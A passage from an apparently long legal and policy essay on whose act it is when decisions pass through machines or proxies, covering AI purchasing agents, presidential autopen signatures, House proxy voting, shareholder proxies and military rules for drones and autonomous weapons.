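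The manufacturer could also argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. The statute may prove weak against this argument, which is very close to the barred defence that the robot chose by itself. Much will depend on how specifically courts define what a defendant should have foreseen. Yao discusses the view that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure isn't. If California's judges accept that view, the bar will have some force. If they require the manufacturer to have foreseen this robot's failure in this market, the old defence will return as evidence about foreseeability. Even on the broader view, as Yao notes, a court still has to divide the fault between user and developer, and the statute contains no formula for that.

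The bar probably doesn't apply to simple scripts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a definition of AI as a system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. The script that bought 800 units makes no such inferences. A defendant would be unlikely to plead that it acted autonomously, just as the Brineys could not have pleaded that about their wire.

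Courts have so far ruled on very few AI agents that act for users. The main example is the dispute over Amazon's website, whose two stages support different conclusions. According to Baker McKenzie, the trial court temporarily barred the shopping agent and found that Amazon would probably win under federal and Californian computer fraud laws. The court didn't accept, at that stage, that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to be on a site.

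The Ninth Circuit's later view, that the user is the one accessing the site, fits the Restatement's treatment of programs as instruments. That view helped Perplexity, the agent's developer, but may be less favorable to users. If visiting the website is the user's own act, a court may be tempted to treat whatever the agent does there without being asked as the user's act too.

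## Signatures and votes made by another hand

The firm may have to pay for parts that nobody there decided to buy, because contract law can bind people to things they never chose. But a few acts, such as a president signing a bill or a legislator voting, are supposed to be the person's own, so lawyers have had to work out how much of them somebody else may do.

### The President's pen

Under the US Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department whether a president could do this by having a subordinate use an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that the President may direct a subordinate to put his signature on a bill he has decided to approve, but may not leave that decision to the subordinate. This can help when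 the President is away from Washington and Congress presents a bill that has to take effect at once, for example to prevent a government shutdown.

The office argued that when the Constitution was written, "sign" had a settled legal meaning that didn't require a person's own handwriting. In 1701 an English chief justice held that a man could orally tell someone else to endorse his name on a bill of exchange (a written order to pay money), and that this was the same as doing it himself. An English statute of 1677 allowed someone else to sign a will for the person making it, in that person's presence and at their express direction.

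The principal's presence mattered a good deal in the older cases. An agent who signed a sealed deed for an absent principal needed written authority under seal, but spoken words were enough if the principal stood by and told the agent to sign. This second arrangement was a form of remote operation at close range. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, explained in 1839 that the law treated such a signing as the principal's personal act, as if the principal held the pen and somebody else guided the hand.

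Government lawyers gradually relaxed the requirement. In 1824 the Treasury Secretary was too ill to write his name, and Attorney General William Wirt advised that the Secretary could use a stamp instead. But he had to keep the stamp himself, and either apply it or have someone apply it in front of him. Wirt also assumed that the Secretary could see well enough to notice if someone passed off one paper as another.

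By 1917 an official no longer had to be present when someone else applied his signature. The Farm Loan Commissioner, who had to sign a certificate on every farm loan bond, could authorise the head of the government's printing bureau to engrave his signature on bonds that the Commissioner had identified by number or other description. Before the bonds went out, the Commissioner had to satisfy himself that the certificate was true. The test was whether the signature was his "own conscious and deliberate act." A list of bond numbers is a simple script, since it determines where the signature goes and leaves the engraver nothing to decide.

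Some of the Office of Legal Counsel's other cases are less like this. In an 1815 case from New York, a broker bought 10,000 bushels of rye for a man named Isaac Clason and wrote Clason's name in a notebook. The court held Clason to the contract as if he had written it himself. But the broker had also made the contract, and a merchant can let a broker choose the seller and settle the price. If the law on signing bills fully followed such cases, a president could let an aide choose which bills to sign. The office ruled that out, so its conclusion is better supported by the opinions of 1824 and 1917, in which the signature only recorded a decision the official had made.

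### Proving that somebody decided

Wirt said the stamped signature was evidence of the Secretary's assent. An autopen signature is weaker evidence because it looks the same whether the President or an aide ordered it.

The dispute over documents signed by autopen under President Joe Biden is largely about this. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an investigation into whether Biden's aides had used the autopen to exercise presidential powers without him. That October, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee published a report arguing that Biden had declined mentally and that many of the actions, including pardons, lacked an adequate record of his approval. They thought such actions should be treated as void. In November Trump announced that he was cancelling every document Biden had signed by autopen.

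Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself. The committee's Democrats said the former aides who testified had confirmed this, and that nobody had shown any use of the autopen without his authority.

The 2005 opinion allows machine signatures on bills, and the Constitution's clause on pardons doesn't mention a signature, so the use of a machine doesn't settle the matter for either side. The remaining question is what Biden in fact decided. A missing memo doesn't show much, because presidents often give instructions orally. The aides' testimony is the most direct evidence available, but the Republicans accuse those same aides. A lot therefore depends on who has to prove what. If people who received pardons had to produce a record of the President's approval, some would lose their pardons because of bad filing. Most of the documents would probably stand if the challengers had to prove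 that he never approved them.

Part of the dispute concerns how Biden made the clemency decisions. He told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that he had decided on every grant, but for large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria rather than each name. Presidents had granted clemency by category before. Jimmy Carter's 1977 pardon of Vietnam draft evaders didn't list them by name.

If Biden's criteria for releasing prisoners were exact, such as a type of offence and a length of time served, the staff who compiled the list of names were following a script. Each release was then Biden's decision, even if he never heard the prisoner's name. If the staff had to judge who deserved release, they made some of the choices themselves, and it is hard to say whether he had delegated the decision or only the work. The autopen has no discretion in either case, so whose decision it was depends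 on how much discretion the people preparing the documents had.

### Exact instructions for every vote

The House of Representatives had to draw a similar line in May 2020, when the pandemic made it dangerous for members to meet. Its solution was House Resolution 965, whose text is in the Congressional Record's *Authorizing Remote Voting by Proxy* (2020). An absent member sent the Clerk of the House a signed letter naming another member as proxy. The letter alone wasn't enough to cast a vote. For each one, the proxy had to:

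1. obtain an exact instruction from the absent member,
2. announce the intended vote on the floor immediately before casting it, and
3. vote as instructed.

Nobody could be a proxy for more than ten members at once. An absent member could change proxies or revoke the arrangement at any time, and voting in person revoked it automatically.

In August 2020, DelBene (2020), a member from Washington State, used such a letter to make her colleague Denny Heck her proxy. The form included a reminder that she would have to send separate instructions for each vote. James McGovern, who chaired the Rules Committee, wrote in a letter to members, quoted by the postal workers' union NALC, that a proxy "has no discretion". The proxy could not cast a vote without an exact instruction on it. In the debate on the resolution, McGovern called it a lie that members would be giving away their votes.

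This was stricter than some earlier practice. Legislative Procedure's *Proxy Voting and the Constitution* notes that the House once allowed general proxies, which carried no instructions, on procedural votes. The House later banned all proxy voting, starting with the 104th Congress in 1995. In their summary of the 2020 resolution, the House Rules Committee Democrats stressed that it didn't create a general proxy.

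The House was also stricter than the Justice Department about signatures. The House Rules Committee's *Remote Voting by Proxy Regulations Pursuant to House Resolution 8*, which governed the next Congress, required an original signature on the letter naming a proxy. A member therefore couldn't sign that letter with an autopen or a stamp, even though a president could sign a bill by autopen. Presumably the House wanted the letter to prove that the member had personally made the choice, which is the kind of proof people later wanted from the Biden White House.

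A House proxy was a free adult who knew what the vote was about, but had no say in how to cast it. The vote was therefore not the proxy's own act in the way that the colleague's purchases from her own budget are hers. Heck could have voted no on a bill for himself and yes for DelBene a minute later, and nobody would have accused him of changing his mind, because only the first vote would have expressed his decision. To decide whose act it is, we have to ask both whether a free human being stood between the person and the act and whether that human being was free to decide its content.

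### Texas and the missing quorum

On 23 December 2022, the House used the proxy rule to pass a $1.7 trillion spending bill by 225 votes to 201. The bill included the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make allowances such as time off for medical appointments. Texas sued in 2023 to stop the federal government from enforcing the Act against it. It argued that too few members had been in the room, not that the proxy votes belonged to someone other than the absent members.

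The Constitution makes a majority of each chamber "a Quorum to do Business", which in the House is 218 members. Only 205 members voted in person, but the House also counted as present the 226 who voted by proxy (228 by the dissenting judge's count). A federal judge sided with Texas in 2024.

On 15 August 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision by two votes to one. In *State of Texas v. Bondi*, Graves (2025) pointed out for the majority that the clause doesn't mention physical presence. Since 1789, Congress has passed measures by unanimous consent, often with only a handful of members in the room, because the chamber presumes a quorum unless somebody objects. The quorum rule exists to stop a minority from legislating for everyone, but over 99% of House members had taken part in this vote.

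Judge Cory Wilson dissented. He accepted that the House can choose how to count members who are present, for example by calling the roll or having them walk past tellers, but he didn't think it could redefine presence. The clause also lets a smaller number of members "compel the Attendance of absent Members", and Wilson thought this made little sense unless absence was physical. If absence could mean inattention, the power would amount to rousing members who were daydreaming. The majority had answered that a Congress meeting online could order its missing members to log on.

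On 14 January 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the panel's ruling in *State of Texas v. Bondi* (2026) and ordered a rehearing before the full court. Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026) reported that Texas had asked for the rehearing.

Nadler, DeLauro and colleagues argued in *Brief of Five Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2026), filed for the rehearing, that courts should not review the House's proxy voting rule at all. They warned that requiring physical presence could leave Congress unable to act in an emergency. The Washington Examiner's *Fifth Circuit grills DOJ on legality of House’s pandemic-era proxy voting policy* (2026) reports that at the argument on 12 May the government's lawyer, Sean Janda, said the House could define presence for itself. One judge objected that there was no earlier example, going back to 1789, of anyone sending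 a proxy to be present for them.

On 20 November 2026, the full court ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight. Raymond (2026), in *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules*, reports that Wilson wrote the opinion this time and that Graves dissented. The majority held that the clause requires physical presence, but barred the government only from enforcing the pregnant workers provision against Texas. Graves asked why the ruling should affect only one small part of the bill if the House had passed all of it unconstitutionally. Durbin (2026), in *Appeals court says federal law requiring accommodations for pregnant workers is unconstitutional*, quotes an advocacy group that expects an appeal to the Supreme Court.

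The votes were still the absent members' own. In his 2025 dissent, Wilson wrote that the Quorum Clause concerns presence rather than voting, and he left the question of remote voting undecided. Four members of Congress had told the panel, in a brief that Graves quotes, that members had not assigned away their right to vote. Some had changed their votes through their proxies while voting was under way. A proposal in the 2025–2026 U.S. Congress would let members vote by proxy with exact instructions but wouldn't count those members towards a quorum.

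The panel's majority treated being present as something rules can create, as when a corporation files for bankruptcy through its lawyers. The full court thought it was more like eating lunch, which nobody can do by proxy. The full court's reading seems closer to how people ordinarily talk about attendance, but it means that an act can be a person's own and still not count.

An absent member can also affect the result through "vote-pairing", in which a present member who would have voted the other way withholds their vote to cancel out the absence. According to the Washington Examiner, a bipartisan group tried in 2025 to let new parents vote remotely, but Republican leaders agreed only to vote-pairing. Nobody casts a vote for the absent parent under this arrangement, so the question of whose act it is does not arise.

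### The shareholder's card

Company law allows proxies more readily. Few shareholders of a large American company attend its annual meeting. Most of those who vote return a proxy card, which authorises named people, often the company's own officers or directors, to vote their shares. Under Rule 14a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the card must generally let shareholders approve, disapprove or abstain on each separate matter. If shareholders mark a choice, the people named on the card must follow it.

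If a shareholder signs the proxy card but leaves a matter blank, the proxy may still vote on it, provided the card states in bold type how the proxy will vote. The rule also lets the proxy use its own judgment on some matters, such as a proposal the company didn't learn about in time to put on the card.

Suppose a shareholder marks "against" on executive pay on a proxy card, leaves the choice of auditor blank and signs. At the meeting, somebody unexpectedly proposes a new committee, and the card gives the proxy discretion over such proposals. The proxy votes the shares on all three matters. The vote on pay was the shareholder's decision. The vote on the auditor followed a default that the shareholder could have read, and perhaps did. The vote on the committee was the proxy's decision, though the company will count it as the shareholder's. One signature covers all three votes, so the question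 of whose act it was needs a separate answer for each.

Shareholders can usually revoke a proxy before the vote by sending a later proxy card or voting at the meeting. Rule 14a-4 also normally limits a proxy to a single meeting, which prevents shareholders from giving away their votes for years and forgetting they did so.

The oil company Exxon Mobil found a partial way around that limit. In September 2025 the SEC's staff told the company they wouldn't object to a programme in which small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. Participants get a yearly reminder, can leave at any time and can still vote differently at a particular meeting.

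Some standing instructions are scripts. An investor who instructs a proxy to vote against every director who sits on more than four boards has settled those votes without knowing any names. The Exxon instruction is just as mechanical, but its input is the board's later recommendation. The buying script responded only to a price, whereas Exxon's directors choose their recommendations freely and have a stake in the result. A shareholder who joins decides to trust the board and leaves nearly every other decision to it. So a script with no discretion can still give the decision to someone else if it responds to that person's choice.

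### Software that recommends votes

Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, many of which hold their meetings in the same few weeks. Most vote under written policies. Many also pay proxy advisers, firms that research the proposals and recommend votes, and some advisers' platforms can fill in a client's votes and submit them automatically. In 2020 the SEC told investment managers who use such platforms to consider what they would do if a company published new information after the platform had filled in the votes but before the deadline.

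Some managers are now replacing the advisers with AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset management business was dropping outside proxy advisers for its votes at American companies. An internal AI system called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and advise the portfolio managers.

On that description, the software prepares the votes and people decide them, though how much they decide depends on what they check. A portfolio manager with hundreds of recommendations to get through may depend on the software as much as Sparrow's fighter pilots did on their icons. Knowing how often the managers vote against the system would help, but a low rate could mean either that the recommendations were good or that nobody read the proposals.

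The type of policy also matters. Software can apply a limit on board seats by counting them, but a policy of supporting pay that rewards long-term performance requires judging what counts as long-term and which performance matters. When a language model makes that judgement, the investor has configured the vote, even if the policy document looks detailed.

An SEC rule requires investment advisers who vote their clients' shares to have written policies designed to ensure that they vote in the clients' best interest. American regulation places little weight on which employee or program made the judgement. Clients didn't choose the individual votes even before AI, because fund managers already voted at their own discretion as the clients' proxies. The change for clients is that the people obliged to act in their best interest may now be further from the choice.

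### How far the comparison goes

The three kinds of proxy line up fairly well with the three ways of acting through a machine:

| | Instructed proxy | Standing policy | Discretionary proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest mode | Remote operation | Scripting | Configuring |
| What the principal decides | This vote | A rule for later votes | Who will vote, and perhaps with what aim |
| What happens if an unexpected proposal comes up | The proxy asks for an instruction or doesn't vote | Nothing, unless the rule has a default | The proxy decides |
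| Whose decision determines the vote | The principal's | The principal's, unless the rule follows somebody else's choice | The proxy's |

The comparison is weakest where it relies on the proxy being human. Heck had to agree to serve as DelBene's proxy, and he could have refused to cast a vote he thought was disgraceful. Refusing after he had accepted the instruction would have broken the House's rules, but the refusal would have been his own, and DelBene could have named someone else. An autopen can't refuse, and it can't notice that somebody has put the wrong bill under the pen, as an alert secretary might.

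An AI agent is somewhere in between. It may flag a strange instruction or decline to carry it out, because developers train models to refuse some requests. But the refusal may then reflect the developer's policy more than any decision attributable to the principal or the agent. The agent also owes nobody a duty. A fund manager who votes carelessly can lose clients or face the regulator, but if the firm's AI purchasing agent chooses badly, any breach of duty is by the people who built or deployed it.

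Human go-betweens can also testify. The committee investigating Biden's autopen could question his aides about what he had told them. The House's proxy rule produced better evidence because the proxy announced each instruction aloud before voting, when the absent member could still correct it. The manager could similarly require the purchasing agent to state the quantity and price, then wait before placing an order.

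In the House, though, the absent member decided how to vote, whereas the figure of 180 units would still come from the agent. Even so, the manager's approval can be the manager's own act. Presidents don't write the bills Congress sends them and can't change them, but signing one is a personal act because the President can also refuse and send it back with objections. A manager who considers the 180 units and could have refused is in much the same position, but one who clicks without reading has only supplied the signature.

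## Military rules for drones and autonomous weapons

Armies have more reason than firms to care who made a decision, because people may die as a result. Military lawyers also have long experience with weapons that strike far from the people controlling them.

### Who fires a drone

An American Reaper drone normally has a crew of two, who may sit in Nevada while it flies over another continent. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its missiles. The sensor operator works the camera and keeps a laser pointed at the target for the missile to follow. Intelligence analysts elsewhere may be watching the same video. The crew usually needs approval from a commander with authority over the strike before attacking.

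One person may observe, another authorise an attack and a third fire. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan and reported that the vehicles carried armed fighters. An officer on the ground relied on this report and approved an attack, and American helicopter crews fired, killing as many as 23 civilians. The army's investigator blamed, among other things, inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew. The officer decided to attack and the helicopter crews fired, but the mistake about who was in the vehicles came largely from people who did neither.

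Distance alone changes none of this. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions puts the duty to check targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", wherever they are. Gunners were killing people they couldn't see long before drones existed, and those killings were still regarded as the gunners' own acts. A drone crew that has watched a house for days may know its target much better than a gunner does. The crew can also keep control for longer than someone firing a rifle from 50 metres away, who can't redirect the bullet. A missile may take 20 or 30 seconds to arrive, and if a child walks into the picture, the sensor operator can steer the laser, and the missile with it, into an empty field.

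The main American policy on weapons with some autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers armed platforms whether their operators are on board or elsewhere. It is usually known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers it an inadequate response to the risks, counts remotely operated armed drones among the semi-autonomous weapons the directive governs.

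### Answering for the crimes of others

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that other people committed. Suppose a colonel's soldiers shoot prisoners. If she ordered it, she is guilty because of what she did herself. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers people who order a crime or commit it through someone else. If she gave no such order, she may still be guilty under Article 28. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

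1. forces under her effective control committed the crime,
2. she knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances,
3. she didn't take the necessary and reasonable steps in her power to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution, and
4. the crime resulted from her failure to control those forces properly.

Under Article 28, the colonel is responsible for the killings, although the soldiers committed them. She is like an employer whose employee injures someone, except that she must have been at fault herself and can go to prison.

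Distance can matter when a commander is tried for his troops' crimes. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who had sent his militia into the Central African Republic, for murders, rapes and looting by his troops. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. Bemba's distance limited what he could do about other people's choices, but a drone pilot can't make the same excuse, because no one else's choice comes between firing the weapon and the explosion.

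Article 28 is a poor fit for a weapon that picks its own targets, because it requires a crime by the commander's forces. Suppose the colonel sends out a machine instead of soldiers, it kills the prisoners, and she should have known that it might. The machine hasn't committed a crime, because crimes under the statute generally require intent and knowledge. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the colonel committed one herself, and carelessness probably isn't enough for that. Innocent agency doesn't help the prosecutor either, because the colonel, unlike the poisoner who uses a nurse, didn't know that a killing would result. A careless commander might therefore be safer from prosecution if she uses machines than if she uses soldiers.

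### Who selects the target

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Other autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the target | The operator | The weapon | The weapon |
| What the operator can do after activation | Depends on the weapon | Step in and stop an attack | Possibly nothing |
| Example | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself | A drone that searches for radar transmitters and destroys them |

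A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, home in on them and decide when to fire. As long as a person selected the target, none of this counts under the directive as the weapon selecting it. By that standard, an AI agent buying parts from a named supplier would be semi-autonomous if it chose only the hour at which to buy 180 of them, but not if it chose how many to buy.

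The same hardware can fall into different categories. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so they might find the wrong one. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the missile will detect only the selected targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. The drones can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator who can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

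An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, doesn't count. This distinction is sensible because an operator who names a model has only described what to look for, without making a decision about any particular tanks.

Just Security tests the definition with a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility if those attacks were unlawful. The answer should probably depend on how the drones find the tanks. If something has tracked each tank since the first sighting, these are still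 the tanks the commander chose. But if the drones attack any tank of the right shape within a few miles, they are matching a type of target, which the definition excludes.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover mines, although a mine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon fairly well, since nobody has to do anything further once it is armed. The exclusion isn't evidence about authorship, because other rules have long governed mines, including a protocol to the UN's treaty on conventional weapons. As far as authorship is concerned, a mine is much like the Brineys' spring gun.

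### What the directive asks of people

The directive requires a weapon to be designed so that the people who command and operate it can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it never defines "appropriate". Just Security notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That argument is reasonable, but leaving the term undefined also makes the standard hard to fail.

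Other parts set more specific duties. People who authorise, direct or operate such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's own instructions on when it may fire). The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. These duties partly meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because they require people involved in using the weapon to understand it.

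The weapon must also finish each attack within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant limits. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more input. Under the same rule, an AI purchasing agent would have to stop and check with the manager before placing an order the manager hadn't intended. But the rule works only if someone has turned the intention into something a machine can check. That is easy for a two-hour limit or a map boundary, but much harder for an intention not to hit anyone who is trying to surrender.

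Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the approval, and neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as the supervised weapons select only objects, not people, as targets.

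The directive also defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Under the directive, the aim is to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, which doesn't mean avoiding risk by never attacking. So the department accepts in advance that some people may die in attacks that no one chose to make on them, an attitude Sparrow thought unsuitable for weapons that choose their own targets.

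### Deciding by switching it on

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires an informed human decision before the use of force, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That decision can come when a commander authorises the weapon and an operator launches it or switches it on. The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack, although many people believe American policy does. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023, says the omission of those words was intentional. The directive also doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

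If so, a strike might be a person's own act because that person activated the weapon, even if the weapon then chose what to hit. The strength of this argument depends on how much the person decided when activating the weapon, and Horowitz's examples differ a lot on this.

The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to automatic when too many missiles or aircraft are coming in for a human to track. The gun then shoots at whatever is flying at the ship, so the operator knows roughly what its targets will be. It is doing little more than following a script, so it is not hard to attribute the shots to the operator.

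Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise aircraft and that nobody can recall. A commander authorises force, a pilot launches the missile, and it searches for a target. Horowitz thinks this differs from existing radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker. That is true if the pilot has a particular aircraft in mind, but if the pilot launches the missile towards an area where enemy aircraft are likely to be, the seeker selects the target, which a human used to do.

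In Horowitz's harder case, a commander sends a group of uncrewed aircraft into a war zone to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft find the bombers on their own and fire without further approval. Horowitz says the commander who authorised the mission would be accountable and responsible for the use of force. That may well be the right rule, but it doesn't show that each attack was the commander's own act. The colonel is likewise responsible under Article 28 for killings that were her soldiers' acts.

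A commander who orders autonomous aircraft to destroy every enemy bomber in a certain zone before noon has decided by category, like a president who grants clemency by exact criteria. If the aircraft apply that category faithfully, the commander has settled what they will attack without having seen any of the targets. Recognising a bomber takes some judgement, since a machine could mistake an airliner for one, but the order is clear enough that each identification is either right or wrong.

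An order to attack enemy fighters in a town is different, because the commander hasn't precisely defined who counts as a fighter. The machine has to decide whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine weapons that reliably identify ships and planes than ones that judge whether an individual person is a lawful target. His point is about testing, but it matters just as much for authorship, because the commander decides less by switching the machine on when more of the judgment is left to it.

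Horowitz also explains that the United States has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. The objection is fair for some uses of the phrase, but not for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, which doesn't require anyone to be watching. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) nevertheless argues for meaningful human control of the department's AI. American policy has been stricter for nuclear weapons. In a 2022 review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

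### What happens when the signal goes

The war in Ukraine has made these distinctions hard to apply, because both sides jam the radio links that remote operation needs. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but that each drone could keep going without a signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera, and explode on impact. Those strikes fit the semi-autonomous category quite well, because a person had chosen the group before the link failed.

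Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U drone autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Israel's Harpy drone was already finding and destroying enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, but its targets are unusually easy to identify because radars can be recognized by the signals they transmit.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a person chose the target. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The drone could probably have been used either way, and its wreckage would look the same in both cases.

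### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update had to keep pace with AI and ensure that the systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force.

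It does contain a rule that no company may have the ability to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for authorship because a developer's choices can affect what an AI system does for its user, as with the firm's purchasing agent. The rule makes it harder for a developer to change those choices later without telling anyone, but it doesn't remove the influence of the original training, which the commander didn't choose either.

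Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, wrote to the Defense Secretary a week later to object to a rapid revision of the autonomous weapons policy. He worried that it might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he also warned that an enemy could deliberately manipulate weapons put into service too quickly. If a hacked weapon hit an ally's troops, the ally might close its bases to American forces. The commander who switched on the weapon would probably not be the author of that attack, because a hostile and fully informed person had chosen it, as in Hart and Honoré's example of the stranger with the petrol.

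The Pentagon has also revised its general doctrine for choosing targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 25 June on the revised doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it and hasn't published. The doctrine reportedly includes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and describes them as a development from today's systems with a human in the loop. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

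Only a few phrases of the doctrine are public, and they don't make clear what counts as an action that AI starts. It could be launching a missile, moving a camera or putting a building on a list for somebody to consider. If the phrase covers launches, it goes no further than Directive 3000.09 already allowed for some weapons. But a targeting doctrine applies to the whole process of choosing what to attack, and much of the AI in that process isn't a weapon under the directive's definitions.

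Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern that software might produce the target lists. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. This makes sense, because if a program picks a house and a pilot then bombs it, the bomb is semi-autonomous and the directive's central question, who selected the target, gets the misleading answer that the pilot did.

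The Senate committee's draft is more cautious. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and adds that systems must let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. But responsibility isn't the same as authority. A general is ultimately responsible for many decisions that sergeants make, and could be responsible in the same way for decisions that a machine makes. Writing "judgment" into law would probably do more to keep humans making the decisions, if Congress also defined the term.

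### A few seconds to veto

Militaries want to give machines more of the work partly because of speed. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told reporters that AI is greatly increasing the pace at which commanders have to observe, decide and act. ABC17 News, which quotes him, notes that whoever completes that cycle fastest has an advantage. It also describes a demonstration of Maven, Palantir's targeting software, which identifies possible targets and passes them to military leaders to consider. A Pentagon official said this previously took eight or nine separate systems.

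Jamming gives armies another reason to let weapons act without a human's approval. If the enemy can cut the link, a weapon that needs this approval may be useless when its side needs it most, as Horowitz argues about a possible war in the Indo-Pacific. The number of uncrewed weapons is also likely to grow, and nobody could find enough pilots to steer every cheap drone by hand. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

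Critics usually object that people who have only seconds to stop an attack aren't really deciding anything. Wondrasek cites the scholar Craig Douglas Albert, who argues that oversight means little when people approve things mechanically under time pressure. The most troubling example is Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of people to target in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person. At that rate, one operator could review more than 1,400 people in an eight-hour shift.

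A short time can still be enough. The Phalanx operator may have only seconds to notice that the gun is turning towards a friendly helicopter, but the check is simple and the operator has trained for it. The navy and the operator made most of the decisions earlier, when the navy worked out what the gun should shoot at and the operator switched it to automatic. With a list of names, nobody has made an earlier decision about each man on it. A human can judge whether he is a lawful target only in those 20 seconds, which isn't long enough to read his file.

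What happens if the human does nothing also matters. A strike that needs a pilot's approval doesn't happen without it, whereas a system that starts the attack itself will go ahead unless the officer monitoring it steps in. An officer who was slow to use the veto has failed to prevent a killing, which is closer to the colonel's position under Article 28 than to the drone pilot's. Moving an officer from approving to monitoring may therefore change what the officer is responsible for, even if the screen and the information stay the same. The commander who turned the system on has done more than the monitoring officer, but may have known nothing about the man on the list.

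Some proposals try to make the human's part more than a formality. Wondrasek describes several from Eli Talbert:

- The analyst who finds a target shouldn't be the commander who authorises the attack.
- The software should hide how confident it is until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
- Someone should have to write a one-sentence reason for the strike.

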